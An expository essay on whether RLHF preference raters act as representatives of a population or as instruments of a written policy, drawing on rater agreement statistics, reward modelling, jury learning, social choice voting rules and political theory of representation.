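# Preference Raters as Representatives of a Population or as Instruments of a Written Policy

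## What preference raters do, and two views of their role

Preference raters are people AI developers pay to compare a language model's answers. A rater reads a prompt and two answers to it, then picks the better one. Developers collect tens of thousands of these choices and train the model on them, so that it writes more answers like the ones the raters picked. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Papers on RLHF also call the raters annotators, labelers or crowdworkers.

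Raters' choices affect how an assistant handles medical advice, jokes, insults and politics. There are two views of why a developer should follow these choices. On the representative view, the choices count because the raters stand for a population. On the instrument view, raters only apply a written policy, a published or confidential text on how the model should behave, and add no authority of their own.

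### Hiring and instructing raters

Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores an answer for clarity, tact and good sense. But telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert calls this a core reason why comparisons work so well in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. He also describes collecting these comparisons as one of the most opaque parts of the process. He says that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods behind it.

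*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an old paper but still a good guide. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. The researchers had already done the flagging and ranking themselves, and they set a soft cutoff at 75% agreement with their own labels. Answers that a developer's staff fix in advance to test raters are called reference labels (many papers say gold labels).

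Other rater pools are much larger. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, drew on more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science answers and work experience to judge code.

Raters then receive guidelines, the version of the written policy they are to apply. OpenAI's guidelines for its final evaluations told raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and to put truth and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. They made an exception when one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided the subject was not high-stakes, such as medical advice. For borderline cases, raters were to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant, and ultimately to use their "best judgment". Earlier, when the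 same project was collecting its training data, the instructions had put helpfulness first. A rater who followed the instructions could therefore prefer one answer in training and the other in evaluation. The researchers also answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, so the policy that raters applied came partly from those answers.

### Checking the labels

A developer can compare raters with the reference labels, or with each other. Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label, and among the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data it was 72.6%. That sounds respectable. But two people who toss coins over two options will agree half the time, and if nearly all labels fall on one side they will agree more often than that by luck alone. Kappa corrects for chance:

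κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, asked twenty people whether they personally found each of 200 Twitter posts hateful. Raw agreement was 73.9%, but kappa was 0.20. These figures imply chance agreement of about 67%, which was high because roughly four in five labels were the same. Another twenty people labelled the same posts under detailed guidelines, and their raw agreement was 93.7%, with a kappa of 0.78.

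Where raters use a graded scale (much better, better, slightly better), developers often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises opposite verdicts far more than neighbouring ones. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, started with a weighted kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness scores and reached 0.706 after a round of quality control. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for the newer dataset. This figure calls for some caution because they measured agreement only after filtering the labels. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers, and the researchers kept the three labels that agreed most with each other. They dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. They cite this filtering as one reason for the high agreement.

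In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a weighted kappa of 0.389 using the individual HelpSteer2 labels, including those on pairs that the released dataset excludes for high disagreement. They measured agreement on which answer was better, while the original team measured agreement on each answer's score, so the filtering may not explain the whole gap between the two results.

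A low kappa can result from careless raters, vague guidelines or differences of opinion, and the cause can't be determined from the kappa alone. Zhang and colleagues sampled disagreements between raters in two datasets and sorted them by cause. Over 75% involved matters such as length, level of detail or an ambiguous prompt, while mistakes in the answers played a part in 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. The three researchers who did the sorting agreed only moderately on the causes (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58).

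### From labels to scores, and from scores to behaviour

When several raters judge the same pair, developers must combine their labels into one training signal, usually by majority vote. Wang and colleagues averaged the three labels they kept and rounded the result. OpenAI mostly paid for a single label per comparison to save money, so a dissenting view could enter its data only when a rater who held it was assigned the comparison. This step often discards the strength of a preference too. Lambert describes early work that collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a win or loss.

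The developer next fits a reward model, a language model that outputs a single score for an answer in place of text. The standard recipe is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, derives step by step. Give every answer a positive strength, and suppose that the chance of one answer beating another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Write each strength as e raised to a score r, and the chance comes to depend only on the difference between the scores:

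P(y₁ preferred to y₀ given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₀ are the two answers, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The more one answer's score exceeds the other's, the more likely a rater is to pick it. If y₁ scores 1.4 and y₀ scores 1.0, the predicted chance that a rater picks y₁ is about 60%. Scores of 101.4 and 101.0 would give the same 60%, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

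This formula has no term for the rater, so each answer gets one score regardless of who judged it. A pool in which 60 people firmly prefer y₁ and 40 firmly prefer y₀ therefore yields the same scores as a pool of 100 people who each lean slightly towards y₁. If the developer has already reduced the labels to a majority verdict, the 60–40 split is lost too, and the pair looks unanimous. Zhang and colleagues found this effect in trained reward models, which separated the two answers about as sharply when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every individual label did not remove the effect.

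The last step is to train the main model. InstructGPT had first learned from answers that raters wrote. It then answered about 31,000 customer prompts that had no human labels, and the reward model scored each answer. An algorithm adjusted the main model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

This step does not copy the raters' proportions either. Ignoring a term that OpenAI added to preserve the model's general skills, the ideal solution to the training problem multiplies the starting odds of one answer against another by e^(score gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so a gap of 0.4, which corresponds to a 60–40 split, would multiply the odds by e^20, or nearly 500 million. Real training runs stop well short of the ideal, but a modest majority among raters can still become almost a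 fixed habit in the model. It therefore matters a good deal what the developer does with the minority, or with a majority it dislikes.

### One contested question

Suppose a user asks the assistant for its opinion on a contested political question. Answer A summarises both sides and declines to take one. Answer B gives a reasoned opinion. In a random sample of the public, 60% prefer B, but the written policy requires A.

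On the instrument view, a rater who picks B has made an error. She may have misread the guidelines or followed her own taste in assistants, and the developer should correct the label and perhaps retrain her. If six raters in ten make the same error, that is a reason to rewrite the guidelines more clearly or hire differently, not to let the assistant give opinions, because the raters' job was to say which answer fits the policy, and A does. Anyone who thinks the policy is wrong should raise that with its author. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes a similar view called "extension", in which raters extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers may overrule them freely. The instrument view is slightly narrower because it binds the rater to what the policy's author wrote, which may be less than what the author thinks.

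On the representative view, the same rater has done nothing wrong, and deleting her label discards a view that should count. The sample stands for the public, which is divided on how an assistant should behave here, and her label reflects that division, as do the labels of the 40% who chose A. Coyne calls this model "authority" and attaches conditions to it. One person has no claim to decide such things just because a company pays her to compare answers. Raters gain standing only as a group, and only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer has agreed, at least implicitly, to be bound by them. He likens such a group to a "mini-legislature".

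The representative view differs from market research because it binds the developer. A developer doing market research could treat the 60% as evidence of what people want, weigh it against other things, and keep the policy. Coyne treats this use of labels as a third model, which suits some tasks very well, such as judging whether a dosage is correct. On the representative view, however, a developer needs a better reason than its own disagreement to set the labels aside.

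### Four choices in the pipeline

Coyne applies his models to four decisions that every developer of such a pipeline has to make, and the two views differ on each.

The two views differ most plainly on how to select raters. If raters are instruments, the developer should hire people who reproduce the policy's answers and let go of those who repeatedly disagree with it. A cutoff for agreement with reference labels does this. If raters are representatives, the same cutoff makes the sample unrepresentative. On the contested question, the reference label would be A, so 60% of a representative sample would fail that item. A test built from many such items would screen out the majority before the work began.

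The two roles also call for different instructions. Coyne's example of a question for a rater acting as an instrument is "Which best fits company policy?" A representative should be asked something closer to whether the system should be able to produce this answer at all, or how she, as a member of the community, would weigh helpfulness against harm. Many real guidelines simply ask for the more helpful or less harmful answer, and a rater can read that as a question about what the company wants, what her neighbours want or what she wants herself.

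How a developer checks raters' work depends on what their disagreement means. Röttger and colleagues, writing about data labelling in general and what a dataset is useful for, recommend that its makers decide this in advance. Under what they call the prescriptive paradigm, disagreement needs fixing because either the raters misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. Under the descriptive paradigm, disagreement may reflect a belief worth recording, and kappa no longer measures quality. Two people drawn at random from a public split 60–40 will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and on a set of questions that all split this way, kappa would be zero however carefully everyone worked. A developer who holds the representative view must use other checks, starting with whether the sample resembles the population. It also has a harder time catching careless raters, since an error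 and an unusual opinion can produce the same label.

When a developer aggregates labels, the instrument view lets them treat a minority label as noise around one right answer and remove it by voting or filtering. The filter that Wang and colleagues used would handle the contested question badly on either view. If three raters judge the pair, two firmly for B and one firmly for A, their labels lie more than two points apart and the filter drops the pair from the dataset. If five raters judge it, three firmly for B and two firmly for A, the filter keeps the three B labels because they agree best, discards the two A labels, and sends the pair into training as a clear win for B. On the instrument view, both results are defects because the policy required A. On the representative view, the first result leaves out everyone's preferences and the second leaves out those of 40% of the public.

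How to settle disagreement in a representative pool is less obvious. Coyne starts with majority rule, but adds that it binds a minority best when there are many votes and the losers of one can expect to win others. Another option is to weight ratings by group. Zhang and colleagues built reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, and these were better at distinguishing pairs of answers that divided raters from pairs on which they agreed. This preserves information about the disagreement, but the assistant still has to give the user one answer, and someone has to decide which.

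## The case for raters as representatives of a population

On the representative view, a developer needs a reason to follow its raters even when it thinks they are wrong. The raters' superior knowledge would be a reason, but only until the developer knew better than they did. Coyne uses his authority model to try to provide a reason that still applies when the developer disagrees with its raters.

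### Why a rater's choice might bind a developer

In the authority model, raters' choices give the developer a reason to act because of who the raters are, even if those choices don't convince it of anything. The raters resemble a town council that closes a street to cars. Drivers have a reason to stay out even if they think the council judged badly, because the decision was the council's to make. A pharmacist who tells the developer that an answer gives the wrong dose has a different role. She gives it a reason to believe the answer is wrong, from which it infers that it should train the model differently, and who she is matters only because it makes her likely to be right. Raters with authority can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer, though Coyne adds that this power need not be unlimited.

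The model is most plausible where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter. Coyne would not put the dose to a vote, and he thinks a company may choose its assistant's tone as it likes because the assistant is its product. On political controversies, however, he thinks developers should seek binding input from the community, since otherwise an arbitrary few decide how millions of people hear about public affairs. His example is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. There is a fact about who won, but he thinks refusing to state it raises a question of democratic legitimacy. The example also shows a weakness in the view, because a representative majority could vote to have the assistant withhold a true answer.

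Philosophers have traced authority to consent, fairness, usefulness for some end and democratic representation. Coyne finds that none of these gives a lone rater any authority, so he sets two conditions for raters to have it, that they be selected randomly or representatively and that the developer consent. He supports random selection by citing philosophers who would choose lawmakers by lot. He also appeals to the intuition that most people would recoil at giving one randomly chosen stranger power over them, but might accept giving it to a large group that resembles the public.

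He admits that developers seldom consent explicitly, and looks for consent in how they set up the job and word the instructions. This is weak evidence, because a company that only asks raters which answer they prefer may intend to follow them or may not have written guidelines yet. How the company responds to results it dislikes is better evidence. If it discards the labels or hires different raters, it never meaningfully consented.

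Consent can explain why the developer should follow the raters, but not why anyone else should accept the outcome. The assistant's users did not consent, and Coyne notes that nobody elected the raters, so the case for users accepting the outcome depends entirely on how well the sample represents the population.

His comparison with a "mini-legislature" fits the raters' voting better than it fits the rest of a legislature's work. Legislators also set an agenda, draft bills, amend them and argue. Raters receive prompts the developer selected and answers its model generated, and they can't propose a third answer. They are more like voters in a long series of referendums whose questions someone else wrote.

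One of three objections Coyne answers is that "authority" may seem too grand a word for people comparing chatbot answers on a screen. He replies that he means only an ability to give others somewhat binding reasons that don't depend on knowing better. That is a fair definition, but "somewhat" is vague. If a developer's policy requires answer A but 60% of its raters prefer B, the developer needs to know how much weight to give their preference against its own reasons, and Coyne's model doesn't specify this.

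A harder objection is that raters are usually asked questions such as which of two answers is more harmful. A rater who responds appears to be reporting on the answers, which would make her choice evidence. Coyne replies that many of these questions are so open-ended, and the cases so hard, that her choice is better described as deciding than as reporting. If the question is only which answer she prefers, her choice need not be evidence of anything. But a developer can just as easily treat the same choice as evidence of her taste, and the label looks the same either way.

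The remaining objection is that the developer designs the process and the raters answer to the developer, so they can hardly have authority over it. Coyne points out that governments create agencies that make decisions independently of them and sometimes supervise them. The analogy is sound, but such agencies usually have a statute and some protection against dismissal, whereas the developer or its supplier can end a rater's contract. To make the analogy hold, a developer could publicly commit in advance not to alter the labels or replace raters because of how they chose.

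### Surveying a population and deciding for it

A developer can treat the labels from a representative sample of raters as evidence of what a population thinks (the survey reading) or as decisions made on the population's behalf (the authority reading). The two are easy to confuse because both start from the same sample. Suppose 500 raters favour answer B by 60% to 40%, and a later poll of 50,000 people finds that 55% favour A. On the survey reading, the poll replaces the labels because it is the better measurement. On the authority reading, B stands until the developer convenes the raters again, much as a law stays in force after public opinion turns against it.

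Whom the developer should hire depends on whether raters serve as a survey or as an authority. A survey only needs to be accurate. Coyne notes that a few people with an unusual gift for detecting community standards could in principle do better than a sample, though proportional sampling is the default. A researcher can also correct an unbalanced sample with weights. If people over 45 make up half the population but 30% of the raters, each of their labels gets a weight of about 1.67, and everyone else's get about 0.71. On the authority reading, a gifted guesser has no more standing than anyone else, and weights are awkward because they give some people more than one vote. An equal chance of selection matters even when it does not improve accuracy, because it helps the developer justify the result to someone who was not picked and dislikes it.

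The question must change as well. A survey can ask "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", one of Coyne's examples. It would be an odd question for a legislator, whose job is to vote, not to predict the result. She needs to know that her answer will help determine what the assistant may do.

Telling a rater that she is helping to decide gives her a motive to exaggerate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6 each. If she is honest, the average is 5. If she reports 0, the average falls to 4, closer to the score she wanted. Taking the median removes the incentive, because the median is 6 in both cases. A developer that adopts the authority reading needs such a rule more, since it has told the raters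 that they are deciding.

Agreement between raters is not a sign of quality on either reading, and neither is agreement with reference labels. If the ratings are a survey, a researcher can compare the results with a larger poll, or ask the same people the same questions a month later to see whether their answers are stable. If the ratings are a decision, checking them is more like auditing an election. The auditor checks whether everyone had the stated chance of selection, whether the raters understood the question and whether anyone altered the votes, but not whether the result matches opinion polls.

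The result of a survey is how the raters split, but a decision has to combine their labels into something the assistant can act on. Coyne treats choosing the rule for combining them as a question of fairness, which may call for giving extra weight to members of a minority group.

### A hired rater against Pitkin's criteria

Both readings rest on the idea that a group can stand for a population by resembling it. Political theorists have long argued over whether resemblance is enough, often starting from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin distinguished four views of representation. The formalistic view concerns how a representative gets her position (authorisation) and how the people she represents can punish her or make her answer to them (accountability). The descriptive view concerns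 how closely she resembles them, the symbolic view whether they accept her, and the substantive view whether she acts in their interests. A favourable test case for raters as representatives is a contractor in a rater pool that matches the adult population by age, sex, region and income.

The developer authorised the rater, who got the work by passing its test and signing a contract. The public had no part in this. Coyne's second condition does not change that, because it supplies the developer's consent, not the public's.

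A rater does worse on accountability. The public can't dismiss her and doesn't know her name, while the developer can stop sending her work, so any incentive she has is to please the developer. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge offers a partial answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks punishment often works badly, and that it can be better to select representatives who already want what their constituents want and then have them explain their decisions. Random selection suits the first part of this proposal, because an ordinary member of the public shares the public's interests without any threat of dismissal. Most preference data records only a choice between two answers, without an explanation, but developers could collect and publish raters' reasons.

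The strongest case for treating raters as representatives is that they can resemble the population, but this applies only to the pool as a whole. *The Blind Break and the Invisible Hand, Part 2* (2013), from a series of blog posts on choosing by lot, argues that an individual "statistical representative" is a contradiction in terms, because only the whole sample mirrors the population. This matters for pipelines like InstructGPT's, which mostly used one rater per comparison. Even a perfect cross-section of the public could have affected InstructGPT only through the reward model, which generalises across questions that different people answered.

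Pitkin thought constituents should pick representatives for what they do rather than what they look like, and objected that descriptive representation leaves no room for accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four replies by Anne Phillips. Members of a disadvantaged group gain role models, their presence partly makes up for past betrayals, they raise interests that others overlook, and diverse representation encourages participation and strengthens democratic institutions. Most of these benefits depend on the public seeing its representatives, and it can't see raters. The point about overlooked interests applies best to raters. A rater may notice an insult that the developer's staff would miss, but she can only mark down the answer that contains it and can't put a new subject on the agenda. Iris Marion Young warned that a Latino representative might speak for straight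 Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones, and a rater pool balanced by ethnicity can hide the same division.

Symbolic representation depends on acceptance by the people represented, and they can't accept or reject raters who are anonymous to them. Substantive representation is harder to judge. Pitkin's definition requires the representative to act in people's interests and be responsive to them. A rater who picks the answer she likes may serve people like her well, since their tastes overlap with hers, but she can't be responsive to them because she never hears from them.

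### Lawmakers chosen by lot, and everyone else

A hired pool therefore has a good claim only to descriptive representation. That would be a serious weakness if elections reliably provided the other kinds, but some philosophers doubt that they do. Guerrero's *Against Elections* (2014) argues that choosing political officials by lottery would be better than electing them. Elections make officials accountable only if voters can monitor and evaluate what officials do, and Guerrero thinks most people know too little about public policy for that. If he is right, a randomly selected pool loses less by being unelected than Pitkin's criteria suggest.

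But the assemblies he proposes would do much more than rate. He developed the proposal into a book, *Lottocracy* (2024). Greene (2026), in a review also titled *Lottocracy*, says the first part diagnoses the failures of electoral democracy and the second defends random selection. Another review, Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, describes the procedure. Members of a single-issue legislature, chosen by lot, would first hear from experts, advocates, stakeholders and members of the community, and an assembly of veteran members would oversee the choice of speakers. The legislators would then deliberate before voting.

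A rater usually works alone and learns about the issue mainly from guidelines that the developer wrote. Guerrero's argument for random selection may apply to her, but any part of his case that depends on learning and deliberation does not. A developer could give raters time to learn and deliberate, but after weeks of expert evidence they may no longer think like the public they came from. Their judgments would then be better informed but less representative of public opinion.

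Cristina Lafont objects to citizen panels chosen by lot, even when they deliberate well. In *Deliberation, Participation and Democratic Legitimacy* (2015), she argued that using small panels widely to shape policy would make the political system less legitimate. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she argued specifically against giving them the power to decide. She holds that citizens should be able to see themselves as authors of the laws they must obey, and should receive reasons for those laws that they can accept. People outside a panel would have to defer to its verdict without having authorised the panel or taken part in its discussion. Someone who disagrees with the verdict gains little from knowing that a person of the same age and income sat on the panel.

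The objection is in one way stronger against raters than against citizens' assemblies. An assembly can meet in public and publish its reasons, which outsiders can then dispute. A rater pool produces a file of choices, which the developer may keep confidential. Defenders of panels can reply that a panel with real power may provoke wider public debate instead of replacing it, but this can't happen if the public doesn't know the panel exists.

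In another way the objection is weaker, because an assistant's answer is not a law, and someone who dislikes it can argue with it or use a different assistant. Switching helps less when an employer has chosen the assistant, or when a few similar assistants serve nearly everyone. Lafont's standard also doesn't favour the developer's staff over raters, because outsiders did not authorise the staff either. It does not apply to the survey reading, because a survey is not meant to decide anything.

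### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) showed how a developer could choose whose labels count after the labelling was over. The paper dealt with detecting toxic comments, so its raters judged social media posts rather than a chatbot's answers. Five raters scored each of the dataset's 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters also gave details such as their gender, race, age and political affiliation. Raters disagreed about whether a comment was toxic at all 35.9% of the time. A standard classifier gives each comment one label, which tends to match the largest group's view.

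Jury learning predicts how each rater in a pool would score a comment that none of them has seen, based on the comment's content, the rater's groups and their past scores. The developer specifies what kinds of people should fill the jury's twelve seats, for example six women and six men. The software draws a matching rater at random for each seat, predicts each rater's score, and averages the twelve scores into a verdict. It repeats the draw 100 times and returns the median verdict, along with how often the other juries would have decided differently. The developer can also vary the jury by subject, for instance by adding women when a comment concerns women's rights.

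The predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. Among the racial groups that Gordon and colleagues report, the improvement was largest for Black raters, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given the raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so about two-thirds of the overall gain came from identifying the individual rater. A seat reserved for a conservative man is therefore filled using the predicted rating of a particular conservative man rather than an average across all of them.

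To see what juries people would choose, the researchers recruited 18 moderators of online communities and analysed juries from 16 of them. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found in the dataset, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. They reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments with reversed decisions, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

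The method makes a hidden choice visible, which is an advance on using a majority vote without thinking about it. But the jurors hardly seem to hold the authority. They never read the comment and can't change their minds or decline to vote. The person who assigns the seats can decide a close case. Suppose the software predicts an average score of 0.8 from one group and 1.5 from another, and a comment counts as toxic at 1 or above. With nine seats for the first group and three for the second, the jury's average is 0.975 and the comment stays up. Moving one seat from the first group to the second raises the average to 1.03, so the comment counts as toxic.

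Coyne cites jury learning as a clear example of the authority model, but jury learning does not guarantee the random or representative selection he requires. Ten of the 16 moderators deliberately favoured groups that the sample comments targeted. That may be a good choice, since those groups know most about the harm, but it is the moderator who makes it. Gordon and colleagues describe a fictional developer who builds a jury herself and finds that its decisions make more sense to her and her community. This is close to the instrument view, because the developer still writes a policy, though it now covers whose opinions count rather than which comments are toxic.

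Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the developer is responsible for deciding whose voices the classifier reflects, and they warn that a developer could exclude a relevant group on purpose or use the jury to escape blame. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people affected can challenge it. In their fictional example, the developer goes further and lets members of her community agree on the composition, which gives them the authority to decide.

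### Social choice

Conitzer and colleagues applied a similar idea to chatbots in 2024, arguing that developers should borrow from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. They start with the stakeholders, the people an AI system will affect. If a developer can't ask all of them, it could select a representative group with the methods used for citizens' assemblies. It could also let stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Elections or delegation would provide some of the authorisation that a hired pool lacks.

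The proposal then adds an explicit voting step to training. In one version, several raters rank the same answers, a voting rule combines their rankings into a collective one, and the reward model learns from that. In another version, a model predicts how a person with given characteristics would score an answer. The developer takes a large set of profiles that represents the stakeholders and combines the predicted scores:

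score(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, f₁ to f_N are the profiles, ψ is the model that predicts one person's score, and W is the rule for combining the scores. This method resembles jury learning, except that the profiles must match the stakeholder population and the developer does not pick them seat by seat. It therefore comes closer than jury learning to meeting Coyne's condition on selection, though the people are still simulated.

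Someone must also choose the voting rule, and that choice can decide which answer wins, even among respectable rules that give everyone an equal say. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 people who rank three answers. Four rank them A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A. The Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place, and C wins with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the answers two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which forms a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins.

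Conitzer and colleagues cite research showing that some standard forms of RLHF already use the Borda count implicitly. This is a problem for chatbots, which often produce several nearly identical answers, because adding a near-copy of one answer can change which answer wins. In the contested question, 60 people out of 100 prefer B, the reasoned opinion, to A, the neutral summary. If A2, a slightly clumsier copy of A, is added, the 60 rank the answers B, A, A2, and the other 40 rank them A, A2, B. A then wins with 140 points to B's 120, even though the same 60 people still prefer B to A.

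Researchers have since taken up the programme. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys the field, including proofs that alignment methods, under certain conditions, violate the standards social choice theorists set for a good voting rule. According to the survey, classical social choice theory alone also misses distinctive features of alignment. The example of the copied answer shows a practical risk for the representative view. Even if raters met both of Coyne's conditions, whoever picks the answers they compare could change the result by adding near copies, unless the developer used a voting rule that such copies can't sway.

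## The case for raters as instruments of a written policy

On the instrument view, the developer needs raters who can apply a policy to answers that its writers have never seen. It doesn't need a balanced sample or a voting rule, because the raters aren't voting. A teacher who marks exams to an exam board's scheme does similar work. She may think the scheme gives too many marks for spelling, but she should still follow it, so that identical scripts get the same mark whoever reads them. A parent who dislikes the scheme should complain to the board rather than the teacher.

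### One belief, written down

Röttger and colleagues developed much of this view for text datasets in general. In their descriptive paradigm, the makers of a dataset ask raters for their own opinions, and the labels form a detailed survey of beliefs. In their prescriptive paradigm, the makers choose one belief, write it into guidelines, and ask raters to apply it even if they disagree with it. Neither paradigm is better in general. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive data, while a social media company needs prescriptive data to train a model that applies its content policy. Not choosing between them is a mistake, because the labels then neither survey people's beliefs well nor reflect any one belief consistently.

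*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) applies the distinction to the data that developers use to align language models. It adds that someone has to decide which qualities matter, such as honesty or harmlessness, before anyone can define them. A developer that asks raters for the less harmful answer but never defines harm has chosen the policy's topic and left its content to the raters.

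The prescriptive paradigm and Coyne's extension model, in which raters stand in for the designers, differ on cases the guidelines don't cover. Suppose the guidelines forbid insults but don't mention affectionate teasing. On Coyne's model, a rater picks the answer she thinks the designers would like. A rater who follows only the text has nothing to apply and should report the gap. The most defensible version of the instrument view combines these approaches. Raters apply the text, staff decide the cases it doesn't cover, and those decisions go into the next version. Without that last step, part of the real policy would be raters' unwritten guesses about what the staff like.

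A policy can also set a standard other than its author's own opinions. Coyne notes that designers may want raters to track an objective standard of harm, or the community's standard. A policy might require the dose that a competent pharmacist would give, or language that most adults in a country wouldn't find offensive. The developer should then hire pharmacists, or people who know the country well. These raters would still be instruments, because the policy's author chose the standard and could change it. On the instrument view, developers can therefore use expertise and public opinion, but neither gives a rater the right to set the standard.

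### A belief that people can read

Röttger and colleagues argue that written guidelines create accountability because people can read the belief behind a dataset and challenge it. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of guidance for its raters. This instruction favours answer A, the neutral summary, over answer B, the reasoned opinion, on the contested political question. A critic who wants assistants to give opinions can quote the instruction and argue against it. If OpenAI had only collected raters' preferences, the critic would have had at most a record of their choices and would have had to guess the belief behind them.

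A published policy also helps outsiders tell a mistake from a decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this as one reason for publishing the Model Spec, the company's account of how its models should behave. If an assistant lectures a user who asked for a business plan, the user can look up whether OpenAI intended that, then object to the rule if it did or report a fault if it didn't.

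This argument works only if the developer publishes the policy. According to a Reuters investigation carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Meta had an internal document of more than 200 pages on acceptable chatbot behaviour, which staff and contractors were to follow when building and training the company's AI products. The document permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed these passages after Reuters asked about them. A letter from Senator Markey's office says Meta revised the document later, after Reuters made the rules public, but both accounts place the change after outside attention.

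The Meta case supports the argument from visibility but also shows its limit. Once journalists had the text, they could point to a particular rule, and the company withdrew it. They could hardly have done the same with thousands of unexplained labels. But before Reuters obtained the document, nobody outside the company could challenge it, and Meta declined to provide the updated version.

Partial publication leaves a smaller version of the same problem. OpenAI warns in its *Model Spec* (2025) that the public version may not contain every detail, but says it is fully consistent with the behaviour OpenAI intends. Readers have to trust that claim unless they can also see what raters receive. In *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Bhandari (2023) asks dataset makers to release their annotation guidelines so that others can judge whether the labels suit their purpose.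 A developer that keeps its guidelines secret can't cite visibility as a reason to treat raters as instruments, though it may have other good reasons.

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) rightly separates transparency from legitimacy, arguing that even full publication of a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it governs. Publication lets users quote a bad rule and criticize it precisely, but it doesn't give them the power to change the rule or oblige the author to answer them.

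### Disagreement as a reason for repair

Under the prescriptive paradigm, a disagreement between raters means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. Röttger and colleagues suggest that developers find individual errors with statistical techniques, have experts correct them, or reduce their effect by combining several labels. If the guidelines are unclear or incomplete, whoever wrote them has to clarify or expand them, which may take several rounds of labelling.

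Suppose a policy requires raters to prefer neutral answers on controversial topics, and they split over an answer that states flatly that vaccines don't cause autism. Some think the topic is controversial because people argue about it, while others think it isn't because the evidence is clear. The policy's writers can see from the split that "controversial" has two readings. They can add that a dispute over a well-established fact doesn't count, give an example, and send the affected pairs back to the raters. Under the descriptive paradigm, the same split would be a finding about what people consider controversial, and there would be nothing to fix.

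*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that automates much of this work. A person notices a problem, such as a wrong classification, and says what the result should have been. An AI model redrafts the relevant part of the policy and checks it against the rest, and the person accepts or rejects the draft. The system then regenerates the labelling guidelines and test cases from the new text, so they stay consistent with it. To find ambiguities, the developers have AI graders from several companies apply the policy to real conversations, then look for disagreements. They use several companies' models because models from one family share biases and could agree on a reading even where the text is ambiguous.

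Repair is harder when nobody knows which rule a rater relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters normally record only a label, so the link between label and guideline is lost. It proposes having raters record the guidelines that apply to each item. Asking for both a label and a guideline may not work, because a rater can choose the label first and then look for a guideline to justify it.

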